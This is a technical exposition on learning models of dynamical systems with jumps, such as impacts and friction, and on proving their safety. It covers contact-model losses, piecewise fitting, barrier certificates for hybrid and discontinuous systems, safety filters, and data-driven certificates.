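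Bianchini, Halm and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions*, explain why this kind of loss needs less data. They bound the generalization error, the difference between a model's expected loss on new data and its average loss on the training data. For n samples and k parameters, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

44LR √(k/n) + M √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

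where R limits the size of the parameters, M is the largest possible loss, and L says how fast the loss can change when the parameters change.

They apply the bound to the falling ball with time steps of 5 milliseconds. During an impact, raising the floor by 1 millimetre changes the predicted velocity by 0.001/0.005 = 0.2 m/s. This effect is inversely proportional to the time step h, and so is L for a loss based on the prediction error. Halving the time step doubles L, so keeping the first term of the bound the same takes four times as much data. For a loss like that of ContactNets, which weighs violations of the contact law against prediction errors, L stays bounded as h shrinks. In their example, the prediction-based loss needs over 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the prediction-based loss does badly in practice.

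The two losses also measure different things. Bianchini and colleagues show that, with a suitable weight on the contact law, twice their loss is at least the square of the graph distance, which is the distance from a measured pair of state and next velocity to the nearest pair the model could produce. Like the distance to the completed graph of a step, the graph distance is small when the model puts a jump in slightly the wrong place.

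They consider this an advantage, because measured states are noisy too. But a safety proof compares the model and the true dynamics at the same state, where the error can be up to √(1 + K²) times the graph distance, with K the steepest slope of the model. For the ball, K = 1/h = 200, so a graph distance of 0.01 can correspond to a velocity error of 2 m/s. Placing the floor 1 centimetre too low can cause the same error in one time step. As h shrinks, the factor grows without limit.

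### A separate model for each mode

Another option is to fit an ordinary model in each mode and learn the boundary between them. The brick on the 20-degree slope needs only two constants, an acceleration of 7.96 m/s² at negative velocities and −1.25 m/s² at positive ones. More generally, a piecewise-affine model uses a linear function plus a constant in each mode, and a piecewise-polynomial model uses a polynomial. If the engineer knows which mode each measurement comes from, the Gaussian process formulas apply to each mode separately. The models remain polynomial, so a proof can still use sum-of-squares programming, possibly with a different certificate function in each mode.

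Modeling a bouncing ball also requires a model of the reset. The velocities just before and after each impact lie on the line v⁺ = −0.8v⁻, which a degree-one polynomial represents exactly. The impact heights determine the guard. Flight, reset and guard are all smooth, so the hybrid model represents the jump using only smooth learned parts.

Measurements usually come without mode labels. There are 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, ways to divide 100 measurements between two modes. The best models for any one division are easy to find, but no computer can try every division.

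Finding the best division is hard in general. Suppose that the mode can change for reasons the state does not show, and consider the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. This problem is NP-hard, like checking that a polynomial of degree four is never negative. Take the list 3, 5, 8, whose total is 16, and construct seven measurements of a function with three inputs:

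- at (1, 0, 0), one measurement of 0 and one of 1, and the same at (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1);
- at (3, 5, 8), one measurement of 8, half the total.

Two linear models without constant terms can fit all seven measurements exactly. At (1, 0, 0), one model has to give 0 and the other 1, so their first coefficients are 0 and 1 in some order. The same applies to the other two coefficients. The last measurement then requires that, for one of the models, the numbers with coefficient 1 add up to 8, which is possible because 3 + 5 = 8. For any list of numbers, the fit exists exactly when the list can be split into two parts with equal sums, so a fast method for fitting two linear models would also solve the partition problem.

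The problem becomes easier if the mode depends only on the state and the boundary is flat. With one state variable, the boundary is a single threshold, and 100 measurements allow only 100 divisions, including the one that leaves a mode empty. In d variables, N measurements in general position allow

C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)

divisions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 100 measurements this gives 4,951 divisions in two variables, 3.9 million in four and 1.2 billion in six. A computer that fits 10,000 pairs of models a second would need about 33 hours for the last case. With 1,000 measurements in six variables there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ divisions, and the same computer would need more than 4,000 years.

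Practical algorithms therefore often start with two guessed models and, as in k-means clustering, alternate between assigning each measurement to the model that fits it better and refitting both models, until the assignment stops changing. A classifier then learns the boundary from the assigned measurements. No step increases the total squared error and there are finitely many assignments, so the procedure ends, but not necessarily with the best model. If one initial guess is far from all the data, every measurement is assigned to the other, and the result is a single averaged model. Running the algorithm from many starting points makes this less likely. Mixed-integer programming, which gives each measurement a yes-or-no variable for its mode, can find the best assignment and prove it optimal, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of measurements.

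### The error caused by a misplaced boundary

A model that is perfect within each mode is still wrong wherever the boundary between modes is misplaced. If the learned boundary for the brick is at 0.02 m/s instead of zero, the model applies the acceleration for uphill sliding to a brick sliding down at 0.01 m/s. It predicts +7.96 m/s² instead of the true −1.25 m/s². The error is the full jump of 9.2 m/s², twice the lowest worst-case error a continuous model could achieve, 4.6 m/s².

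A more accurate boundary shrinks the region where this error occurs, but not the size of the error. The same problem affects methods that add a learned correction to a physical model. As Parmar and colleagues point out, if the physical model puts a discontinuity in the wrong place, the correction has to cancel it and create another in the right place.

A bound on how far the model misplaces the threshold is enough for a proof. In the earlier closed loop ẋ = −0.5x + w(x), w changes from 0 to +1 at x = 1, and the polynomial method issued a false certificate. If the engineer knows that there is exactly one threshold, and exact measurements show w = 0 at x = 0.98 and w = 1 at x = 1.03, then the threshold must lie between these two points. The proof has to allow both values of w in this strip and uses the model for the nearer mode outside it. With V = x², the inequality holds in the strip for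 w = 0 but fails for w = 1, so the search certifies only |x| < 0.98. This certificate is correct and close to the true limit at x = 1.

The strip is harder to determine in several dimensions. Many flat boundaries may separate the same measurements, and tilting a boundary by one degree moves it about 17 millimetres at one metre from the pivot. If the boundary is curved, the engineer also needs a limit on how much it can bend between measurements. Noise may also cause the algorithm to assign a measurement near the boundary to the wrong mode. Minimising the squared error does not by itself limit any of these effects.

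ContactNets describes the boundary more compactly, and for the ball, the 2021 theory can bound the error in the boundary's position. Suppose the measurements are exact and the model of a flat floor without rebound is correct. At a hard impact, the graph distance then nearly equals the error in the floor height. If at least one step in ten contains such an impact and the expected squared graph distance is at most 10⁻⁶, the floor height is wrong by at most √(10⁻⁶/0.1) metres, or about 3 millimetres. If a neural network replaces the single number θ, a small expected squared distance no longer bounds the error at every point of the floor.

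The graph networks described above have no such limit. They can have a low average error on test tosses and still predict wrongly near a boundary, such as the one at 44.75 degrees. They also do not represent the boundary explicitly, so an engineer cannot draw a strip around it.

When the state itself jumps, a misplaced boundary also causes an error in timing, as with the two balls released a millimetre apart. If the learned floor is 5 millimetres too low, the velocity of the model's bouncing ball is wrong by 5.4 m/s for about 1.7 milliseconds. Once the real ball and the model's ball have both bounced, their heights differ by only about 9 millimetres. A method that follows whole sets of states through the guard can use this small difference, unlike a bound on the error at each state. But the difference stays small only because the ball hits the floor head-on, whereas an equally small error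 can determine which way a cube balanced on its edge falls.

All these limits require data from both sides of the boundary. If every measurement comes from one side, a piecewise method finds a single mode, and its model is as wrong on the other side as a polynomial model would be.

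## Barrier certificates for systems with jumps

A barrier certificate gives a safety proof that can follow a system through its jumps. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, work with flows ẋ = f(x, d), where d is a disturbance that may take any value in a known set. In its simplest form, their certificate is a differentiable function B that satisfies four conditions:

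- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- ∂B/∂x · f(x, d) ≤ 0 at every state and for every permitted d,
- B(x⁺) ≤ B(x) whenever a reset takes the state from x to x⁺.

We can prove safety by tracking B along any run up to any time T that the run reaches after finitely many resets. Between resets, the chain rule gives the rate of change of B, which is never positive. At each reset, B stays the same or falls. Therefore B(x(T)) ≤ B(x(0)) ≤ 0, and since B is positive at every unsafe state, x(T) is safe.

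The argument holds for any T and does not require solving the differential equations. In one example by Prajna and Jadbabaie, the starting states include a saddle point, and trajectories can stay near it for any length of time. Computing the states reached within a fixed time therefore cannot settle whether the system is safe, but a barrier certificate of degree four proves that it is.

### One function per mode

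For a system with several modes, Prajna and Jadbabaie use a separate function for each mode. A reset from mode 1 to mode 2 then has to satisfy

B₂(x⁺) ≤ σB₁(x),

where σ ≥ 0 is a constant chosen in advance. If B₁ is at most zero before the reset, B₂ is at most zero after it, and the proof works as before. With σ = 0, B₂ has to be at most zero at every state that the reset can produce.

Each function must satisfy the flow condition only for its own mode's vector field, and only at states possible in that mode. If the vector fields, guards and resets are polynomial, all the conditions are polynomial inequalities, and a sum-of-squares program can search for all the functions at once. No polynomial has to approximate the dynamics on both sides of a jump, so the lower bound of J/2 on the model error does not apply.

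### The bouncing ball

Suppose that someone drops the ball from at most 1 metre, and that heights of 1.1 metres and above are unsafe. Let

B = 9.81z + v²/2 − 9.81,

which is the ball's energy per unit of mass minus the energy it has at rest at 1 metre. At the start v = 0 and z ≤ 1, so B ≤ 0. At an unsafe height B is at least 0.98. In flight its rate of change is 9.81v − 9.81v = 0. An impact changes v²/2 to 0.32v², so B falls by 0.18v². All four conditions hold, and the ball never reaches 1.1 metres.

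Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions*, give essentially the same certificate and show that it works if the ball keeps any fraction of its speed between 0 and 1, so an engineer does not need to know that the fraction is 0.8. With the pinball bumper that returns the ball at 1.2 times its speed, B rises by 0.22v² at an impact, so the reset condition fails. The condition should fail, because a ball dropped from 1 metre would rebound to 1.44 metres.

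The first fall from 1 metre takes 0.45 seconds and the whole run takes nine times as long, so the ball bounces infinitely often in about 4.06 seconds. At any earlier time it has bounced only finitely many times, so the proof applies. The model does not define the state after the run ends, so the certificate does not cover it. An engineer can extend the certificate to all later times by adding a mode in which the ball rests on the floor, where B is constant at −9.81. This mode is an extra modelling assumption, since the equations of flight and impact do not imply it.

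This B leaves no room for error in the model of flight. If the true acceleration is −9.81 + d, the rate of change of B is vd, which is positive whenever the error pushes in the direction of motion. Treating falling and rising as two modes solves the problem for errors of up to 2 m/s². Let

B_fall = v²/2 + 11.81(z − 1) for v ≤ 0,

B_rise = v²/2 + 7.81(z − 1) for v ≥ 0.

While the ball falls, v ≤ 0, so B_fall changes at the rate v(2 + d), which is at most zero. While it rises, B_rise changes at the rate v(d − 2), which is also at most zero. At the top of a bounce, v = 0 and both functions have the same sign as z − 1. If B_fall ≤ 0 at an impact, then v² ≤ 23.62, so just afterwards B_rise is at most 0.32 × 23.62 − 7.81 = −0.25.

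The two functions therefore prove that the ball stays below 1.1 metres even if the learned acceleration is wrong by a fifth of gravity in the worst direction at each moment. The impacts remove more energy than such an error can add.

### Where the inequality has to hold

A trajectory can become unsafe only by crossing from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. Prajna and Jadbabaie state a version of their theorem that requires the flow condition only where B = 0, but this version needs further assumptions. Without them, it fails for ẋ = 1 and B = x³, with starting states x ≤ −1 and unsafe states x ≥ 1. B is zero only at x = 0, where its rate of change is 3x² = 0, so the condition holds, but a trajectory starting at −1 reaches the unsafe state 1 in two seconds.

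The check fails here because the slope of B is zero at the boundary. Maghenem and Sanfelice point out that it can also fail when the equation has more than one solution from the same starting point. A one-dimensional version of their example shows this. Let ẋ = √|x| and B = x. The slope of B is now 1, and the rate of change of B along solutions is zero at x = 0. One solution starting at x = 0 stays there, but another, x(t) = t²/4, leaves the set B ≤ 0.

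If the gradient of B is nonzero along the boundary of the set B ≤ 0 and the vector field is locally Lipschitz, it is enough to check the inequality on the boundary. Without these assumptions, the inequality has to hold at all states just outside the set, and in both examples it fails at some of them.

The computer search by Prajna and Jadbabaie is sound even so, because it looks for a stronger condition,

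∂B/∂x · f(x, d) ≤ −λB,

where λ is a polynomial in x and d that the solver may choose. Along a trajectory, B multiplied by the exponential of the integral of λ then never increases, so B cannot change from zero or below to a positive value. For B = x³ and ẋ = 1, no such λ exists near x = 0.

Allowing λ to be nonzero can make it possible to prove safety under much larger disturbances. Prajna and Jadbabaie test a system with three states whose controller switches on when the first state approaches ±1 and off again near the origin. They try to prove that the first state stays between −5 and 5. With λ = 0, their search succeeds for disturbances of up to 0.005. When they alternate between improving λ and improving B, it succeeds for disturbances of up to 1.

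### Model errors that never shrink

In the closed loop ẋ = −x + d, the model error d is at most 0.5 in size. This is the smallest error bound that a continuous model can guarantee for an unknown term with a jump of 1.

A stability proof would use the Lyapunov function V = x²/2, whose rate of change, −x² + xd, is negative for |x| > 0.5 whatever the error d is. Closer to zero the rate can be positive, so the proof does not establish convergence to zero. No other Lyapunov function can establish it either, because a constant error of d = 0.5 is permitted and makes the state settle at 0.5.

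For safety, let B = x² − r². Taking λ = 1 gives

2x(−x + d) + B = −(x − d)² − (r² − d²),

which is never positive if r ≥ 0.5. So every interval |x| ≤ r with r at least 0.5 is invariant, meaning that a state that starts in it stays in it. If the starting states satisfy |x| ≤ 0.8 and the unsafe ones |x| ≥ 1, the choice r = 0.8 proves safety.

An irreducible error rules out a stability proof because it outweighs the controller's correction near the equilibrium. A safety proof can still succeed because it needs the correction to offset the error only on the boundary of a chosen set, where the correction can be larger.

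A certificate can exist only if the safe set is large enough. If states with |x| ≥ 0.4 were unsafe, for example, none would exist, because d = 0.5 drives the state from zero past 0.4. The bound on d must also hold. Overconfident bands from a misspecified Gaussian process would invalidate a barrier certificate, just as they would a stability certificate. No choice of r covers a reset that the model omits, because such a reset is not a bounded d.

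### Discontinuous vector fields

When the vector field f itself jumps, "trajectory" needs a definition. Filippov's definition, which Cortés uses for the brick on the ramp, assigns to each state x a set F(x). This set contains every value that f approaches as the state approaches x, along with all weighted averages of these values. Values of f on sets of zero volume, such as the value exactly at a step, don't affect F(x). A Filippov solution is an absolutely continuous function x(t), meaning one that is the integral of its derivative, whose derivative lies in F(x(t)) at almost every time t.

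Let ẋ = −1 for x ≤ 0 and ẋ = +1 for x > 0, with starting states −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 and unsafe states x ≥ 1. With B = x, the only boundary point is x = 0. The formula gives B a rate of change of −1 there, so the barrier condition holds strictly. But x(t) = t starts at zero and reaches the unsafe state x = 1 after one second. It counts as a solution because its derivative differs from the formula only at t = 0.

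*BarrierBench*, by Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), requires a strict inequality on the boundary. This condition is sufficient for continuous vector fields, because a rate that is negative at a point is also negative nearby. That inference does not hold in general for discontinuous vector fields.

The corrected condition is

∂B/∂x · η ≤ 0 for every η in F(x),

at all states x just outside the set B ≤ 0. In the example the rate just outside is +1, so the condition fails, as it should. Checking every η adds little work. The inequality is linear in η, so if it holds for the limits of f from each side of a jump, it holds for all their weighted averages.

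The brick on the 20-degree slope with ν = 0.5 satisfies the corrected condition. Let B be its downhill velocity v. Just outside the safe set, v is positive and F(v) contains only −1.25, so the inequality holds and a brick pushed uphill never slides back down. A test on the boundary that used the whole Filippov set would reject B, because at v = 0 that set contains positive values.

A polynomial friction model can support nearly the same conclusion. The polynomial of degree 373 was accurate to 1 per cent except at speeds below 0.01 m/s. With B = v − 0.01, the condition only has to hold for velocities just above 0.01 m/s, where the modelled acceleration is between −1.30 and −1.20 m/s² after allowing for the model's error. This proves that the brick never slides downhill faster than 0.01 m/s. The large error near v = 0 does not affect the proof because B is negative there.

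Prajna and Jadbabaie also apply their method to a relay whose output jumps between −10 and +10, connected to a linear system with three states. They ask whether an additional controller could steer the system from one small ball of states to another while keeping it within a distance of 4 from the origin. The controller can be nonlinear and vary with time. The only limit is that the integral of its squared output may never exceed that of its squared input.

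To use this limit, the method requires the rate of change of B to be at most −σ(y² − v²) for a constant σ ≥ 0. B may then rise for a while, but integrating shows that its total change is never positive. A certificate of degree four proves that no such controller exists. The proof covers every controller within the limit, including any learned from data.

### Barrier functions with kinks

Using different barrier functions on the two sides of a jump can fail when the system slides along the boundary between them. Suppose ẋ₁ = 1 for x₁ < 0, ẋ₁ = −1 for x₁ > 0, and ẋ₂ = 1 everywhere. Let B be x₂ − x₁ on the left and x₂ + x₁ on the right, so that B = x₂ + |x₁|. The rate of change of B is zero in each mode, and the two functions agree on the boundary, so every condition for two modes holds. But once a trajectory reaches the boundary, it slides along x₁ = 0, where B equals x₂ and grows without bound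 at 1 per second.

The state reaches x₁ = 0 and then slides along that line, where B = x₂ rises. A hybrid model of this system would have to switch between the modes infinitely often in zero time, but the proof covers only finitely many switches. This gap was harmless for the bouncing ball, but here the certificate fails.

A barrier function with a kink needs a condition that includes the kink. At a point where B has no gradient, the Clarke generalized gradient is the set of all limits of the gradients at nearby points and their weighted averages. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022), in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, give the condition

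ζ · η ≤ 0 for every ζ in the generalized gradient and every η in F(x),

again at all states just outside the safe set. In the sliding example there are two gradients and two velocities at x₁ = 0. The two-mode test checks each gradient only with the velocity on its own side. The gradient from the left, (−1, 1), and the velocity from the right, (−1, 1), have the product 2, which reveals the failure.

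Kinks also arise when a system has several constraints. Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt (2017), in *Nonsmooth Barrier Functions With Applications to Multi-Robot Systems*, combine barrier functions by taking their maximum or minimum. In the sign convention used here, max(B₁, B₂) ≤ 0 means both constraints hold, and min(B₁, B₂) ≤ 0 means at least one does. For a robot that must stay in the square where |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 1, the maximum of the four wall constraints has a kink along each diagonal. At the corner (1, 1), the generalized gradient contains every weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Requiring ζ · η ≤ 0 for all of them prevents the robot from moving further right or up.

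The product condition can be stricter than necessary because it pairs every gradient with every velocity, including pairs that never occur together on a trajectory.

### Control barrier functions and safety filters

So far the controller has been fixed. If the input u is still free, the flow condition becomes a rule for choosing it. For ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, a function B is a control barrier function if at every state in and around the safe set some permitted input satisfies

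∂B/∂x · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −αB(x),

where α is a positive constant. More general versions replace αB by an increasing function of B that is zero at zero. This is the earlier condition with λ = α, so any controller that always obeys it keeps the state in the set B ≤ 0, under the same regularity assumptions. Inside the set B is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so the state may approach the boundary, but more slowly the closer it gets.

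A safety filter applies this rule to a learned controller κ. At each moment it solves a quadratic program that minimises |u − κ(x)|² subject to the inequality above. If the learned input already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Suppose a cart's speed is its input, ẋ = u, and there is a wall at x = 1. With B = x − 1 and α = 2, the filter limits the speed to 2(1 − x). If the learned controller κ commands 1 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged at x = 0.4, where the limit is 1.2 m/s, and reduces it to 0.2 m/s at x = 0.9. If the actual speed may differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.1 m/s, subtracting 0.1 m/s from the limit keeps the cart safe. The guarantee depends only on B, the model and the error bound, not on how κ was trained or how well it performs.

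A filter can itself make the closed loop discontinuous. At states where ∂B/∂x · g(x) is zero, the input has no effect on the rate of change of B. Near such a state, the smallest sufficient correction can be large and change sign from one side to the other. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) gives a sufficient condition for all Filippov solutions of such a closed loop to remain in the safe set, and describes it as possibly conservative. In *Boolean Composability of Constraints and Control Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems*, Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt extend their 2017 results on barrier functions with kinks to systems with inputs.

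Another way to protect a system from an unverified controller is to switch to a safe one when danger is near. Yang, Islam and colleagues do this in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, using a simpler controller that they can prove safe. A barrier certificate for the hybrid system identifies the states from which this controller can still recover, and a monitor checks the current state at every time step to decide when to switch.

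### What an impact does to a safety filter

A state can leave the safe set by flowing out of it or by a reset, and a filter built only on the flow condition prevents only the first. Suppose a drone lands on a hard pad, keeps 0.8 of its speed on impact like the ball, and must never rise faster than 2 m/s. The obvious barrier function is B = v − 2. If the learned controller descends at 3 m/s, B is −5 just before impact, so the filter does not intervene. Just after impact, the drone rises at 2.4 m/s and B is +0.4. No input at the moment of impact can prevent this, because the velocity changes instantaneously.

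The filter has to act earlier, and the reset condition determines how much earlier. The rebound stays below 2 m/s only if the drone touches down at no more than 2.5 m/s. Suppose that it can always produce a net upward acceleration of 2 m/s². For the descent, use

B_down = v² − 6.25 − 4z.

For v ≤ 0 the rate of change of this function is 2v(v̇ − 2), which is at most zero if the drone brakes at 2 m/s² or more. At the pad, B_down ≤ 0 means a speed of at most 2.5 m/s, so the reset leads to a safe state. A drone that descends at 3 m/s now has to start braking 69 centimetres above the pad.

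This approach also tolerates an error in the learned position of the floor. If the floor may be up to 1 centimetre higher than in the model, replacing z by z − 0.01 is enough, because the drone then starts braking a centimetre higher. But if the model has no floor, for example because someone deleted the impacts from the training data as outliers, there is no reset condition to check, and the filter does not protect the drone at touchdown.

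### Safe systems without a simple certificate

A failed search for a barrier certificate does not show that a system is unsafe. Taheri and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Asarin and Maler that safety is undecidable even for systems with piecewise-constant dynamics, so no algorithm, including a better certificate search, can correctly decide safety in every case.

A better search can still find more certificates. Taheri and colleagues had language models propose barrier functions for 100 systems and used automated solvers to check the proposals. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41. It solved 90 when it could look up similar solved problems and revise its proposals after failed checks. Wrong guesses are harmless because the solvers check them. The set contains continuous-time and discrete-time systems but lists no hybrid ones, so the result provides little evidence about systems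 with resets.

Some safe systems have no certificate of the usual kind. Maghenem and Sanfelice consider a safe set with a corner, such as the square, with everything outside it unsafe. They show that no continuously differentiable B describes this set exactly, but their proof assumes that the gradient of B is nonzero at the corner. Without that assumption, the squared distance to the square is a candidate, since it is continuously differentiable, zero on the square and positive outside. Its gradient vanishes on the whole boundary, so a check on the boundary alone would accept any vector field. The engineer therefore has to check the states just outside.

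Their other example rules out every continuous B that depends only on the state. In the plane, let the state circle the origin while its distance r from the origin obeys

ṙ = ½r² sin²(1/r).

The only starting state is the origin, and every other state is unsafe. The origin is an equilibrium, so the system is safe. ṙ is zero on the circles with radius 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on, and between them the state spirals outwards from each circle to the next.

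Suppose that B is continuous and never increases along trajectories. Then its value on each circle is at most its value on the next smaller one. The circles shrink to the origin, where B is at most zero, so by continuity B is at most zero on all of them. But the circles are unsafe, so B should be positive there. (The derivative of this vector field oscillates near the origin. Replacing r² by e^(−1/r) makes the field smooth and leaves the argument unchanged.)

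The example has no safety margin, because any push away from the origin violates safety. Maghenem and Sanfelice recount an earlier theorem about systems that remain safe under small disturbances. Such a system has a barrier certificate that depends only on the state if its vector field is smooth, its starting and unsafe sets do not touch, and the states outside the unsafe set form a bounded set. For smooth engineering systems with some safety margin, the difficulty is usually in finding the certificate B.

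Allowing B to depend on time removes the need for a margin. For flows without resets, including the Filippov version of a discontinuous vector field, Maghenem and Sanfelice prove that a system is safe exactly when a time-varying barrier function exists, provided that the set of starting states is closed and no solution ends early. They trace all solutions that lead to x back over a time t and define B(t, x) as the smallest distance between the states on these solutions and the starting set. In a safe system, no solution leads from a starting state to an unsafe x, so the distance is positive there. This B may be discontinuous, but it is locally Lipschitz if the vector field is. Computing it requires the backward reachable set of every state, which is at least as hard as the problem the certificate was meant to avoid.

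## Barrier certificates built from data or for learned controllers

A barrier certificate computed from a wrong model is as wrong as a region of attraction computed from it. In the earlier closed loop ẋ = −0.5x + w(x), w steps from 0 to +1 at x = 1. With the kernel xy, the 100 measurements below the step gave m(x) = 0 with an error band of ±0.104|x|. If the system starts with |x| ≤ 1.2 and states with |x| ≥ 1.5 are unsafe, then B = x² − 1.44 is a valid certificate for the model, because B falls at a rate of at least 0.79x² for every error inside the band. However, the real system, started at x = 1.2, reaches the unsafe state x = 1.5 after 0.94 seconds.

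Adding barrier certificates to the method of Devonport and colleagues would therefore give it a safety guarantee but not extend it to systems that jump. Any certificate built from data needs an assumption connecting measured states to unmeasured ones. Samari and colleagues sort the methods by this assumption, which may be a known form of the equations, a Lipschitz constant or random sampling.

### Assuming the form of the equations

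If the form of a system's equations is known, one recorded run can replace the model. For example, a discrete-time system with state x and input u might obey x⁺ = ax + bu, where x⁺ is the next state and a and b are unknown. In one run, the state 0.4 with input 0 leads to 0.44, and the state 0.44 with input −0.4 leads to 0.284. Multiplying the numbers from the first step by −0.25 and those from the second by 2.5, then adding them, gives a state of 1, an input of −1 and a next state of 0.6. Because the system is linear, the feedback u = −x takes every state x to 0.6x. An engineer can certify this closed loop without working out a and b, which are 1.1 and 0.5.

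For n states and m inputs, the recorded states and inputs must form a matrix of rank n + m, which means the run was varied enough to determine a linear system. If the measurements are exact and the system is deterministic, the guarantee then involves no probability. Polynomial dynamics need a different representation, built from monomials such as x². *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) names two earlier methods that compute barrier certificates from data but work only for polynomial dynamics: the tool TRUST, which needs only one trajectory, and a kernel method by Schön, Zhong and Soudjani.

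Suppose the linear system also receives a push of +1 whenever x is at least 1. The data and the certificate stay the same, because the recorded run never reaches x = 1. At x = 1.2, the formula predicts a next state of 0.72, but the actual next state is 1.72. The rank condition does not detect this error, because it tests whether the data determine a linear system, not whether the system is linear.

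A longer run allows a better test. If the system is linear and the measurements are exact, adding the next states to the matrix as further rows leaves its rank at n + m. A single step from beyond the jump generally raises the rank. With noisy data, the engineer can instead check whether any linear system fits all the measurements within the noise bound. Either test can detect the jump only if the run crosses it.

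The assumed form can also include the jump. If the engineer knows that the ball's reset is v⁺ = −cv at a floor of known height, one exact measurement of a bounce gives c.

Monotonicity is a structural assumption that allows jumps. A monotone system preserves order, so a state that starts below another never overtakes it. For example, let x⁺ = 0.5x for x < 1 and x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5 for x ≥ 1. An engineer who knows only that the system is monotone measures that 0 leads to 0 and 1.3 leads to 1.15. Every state between 0 and 1.3 must then lead to a state between 0 and 1.15, so the system can never leave the interval from 0 to 1.3. The engineer can prove this from the two measurements without knowing where the jump is.

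The velocity of the brick on the ramp is monotone in this sense. If two bricks on the same slope reach the same velocity, they move alike from then on, so the slower brick never becomes the faster one. An impact breaks this order, because when two balls hit the floor, the one with the lower (more negative) velocity rebounds with the higher velocity.

### Assuming a Lipschitz constant

The barrier condition at a state x can be written as h(x) ≤ 0. The Lipschitz approach, like the 2016 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, checks this condition on a grid, with a margin for the states between grid points. If μ is the largest value of h on the grid and every state lies within ϱ of a grid point, the test is μ + Lϱ ≤ 0, where L is the Lipschitz constant of h. Samari and colleagues point out that for a deterministic system this guarantee, too, involves no probability.

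As an example, suppose x⁺ = 0.6x for states between 0 and 1.2, and the next state must be at most 1.2, so h(x) = x⁺ − 1.2. Twelve samples at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 1.15 give ϱ = 0.05 and μ = −0.51. With L = 0.6, μ + Lϱ = −0.48, and the test succeeds. If the push of +1 starts at x = 1.18, all twelve measurements stay the same, but the state 1.19 leads to 1.71, which is above the limit of 1.2.

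No finite L is correct for this system. Estimating L from neighbouring samples gives 0.6 as long as no pair straddles the jump. If a pair does, the estimate is roughly the size of the jump divided by the spacing. Lϱ then stays near half the jump however fine the grid is, so the test may reject a system whose jump is harmless.

The engineer also has to start the system from every grid point, which takes about three million starts with twelve samples per axis and six states.

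### Random sampling and rare modes

The scenario approach, which Samari and colleagues group with PAC learning, does not require continuity. An engineer runs the system from N independently drawn states and finds no violation. If the true probability of a violation were above ε, the probability of seeing none would be below (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1 per cent and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, this requires 1,375 runs without a violation for any system.

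If the robot enters a dangerous mode in one of every 1,000 starts, the probability that 1,375 runs never enter it is 0.999¹³⁷⁵, or about 25 per cent. The guarantee is still correct, since 0.1 per cent is less than 1 per cent, but a robot that starts 10,000 times will enter the mode about ten times. Lowering ε to 0.1 per cent requires 13,809 clean runs.

These figures are for a claim fixed in advance. If the same samples also determine v coefficients of a barrier, and finding them is a convex problem, a sufficient number is

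N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + v + 1),

where 1 − δ is the confidence. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 70 in four. For ε = 1 per cent and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 5,964 and 16,964 samples.

The guarantee also depends on what is sampled. A scenario program for a barrier typically samples single states and checks one step from each, so the 1 per cent refers to states, not whole runs. The pinball bumper that returns the ball at 1.2 times its speed shows the difference. With time steps of one millisecond, heights uniform between 0 and 1 metre and velocities uniform between −4.43 and +4.43 m/s, only 0.11 per cent of states lead to an impact in the next step. The energy certificate for the ordinary ball satisfies its condition at all the others. It is therefore true that the condition fails at no more than 1 per cent of states, yet every ball dropped from 1 metre rebounds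 to 1.44 metres. In 22 per cent of experiments, none of 1,375 sampled states would lead to an impact. A single sampled run would reveal the problem, because every ball dropped from 1 metre hits the bumper within half a second.

The guarantee also requires the robot's later starts to follow the same distribution as the engineer's samples, whatever that distribution is. Samari and colleagues consider the approach best suited to simulators, because independent restarts are costly on real machines. However, simulated runs cannot reveal the dangerous mode if the simulator lacks it, no matter how many are made.

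### Barriers learned with kernels

When the next state is random, a barrier can often only bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose a barrier B is non-negative everywhere, at most η on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones, and its expected value rises by at most c in each step. Then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most η + cT.

Checking the last condition requires the expected value of B(x⁺) for every state x. Kernel methods estimate it from N recorded transitions as

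kₓᵀ (K + NλI)⁻¹ b,

where b is the vector of barrier values at the observed next states and λ is a small constant. This is the Gaussian process mean with b as the labels and Nλ as the noise variance. Researchers call the underlying object a conditional mean embedding, since it represents the distribution of the next state as an element of an RKHS.

Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, require the barrier B to work for every alternative in a set around this estimate. They write B as a finite sum of sine and cosine waves, which makes the barrier conditions linear in the coefficients. Enforcing slightly tightened conditions on a finite lattice of points guarantees that the original conditions hold everywhere, so a linear program can find B. The software tool LUCID uses the same approach.

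Casablanca and colleagues illustrate LUCID on the system x⁺ = 0.5x plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, with initial states |x| ≤ 0.5 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 0.9. LUCID certifies that the system stays safe for 15 steps with a probability of at least 93.07 per cent. For two two-dimensional nonlinear systems, it uses 1,000 transitions to certify lower bounds of 63.17 and 51.63 per cent over five steps. For a car overtaking another under neural network control, the bound is 53.66 per cent and takes 94 minutes to compute. These bounds are loose, since simulations from selected initial states give safety probabilities of about 95 to 100 per cent. For the two nonlinear systems, the certificates apply only to the distribution estimated from the data and do not account for error in that estimate.

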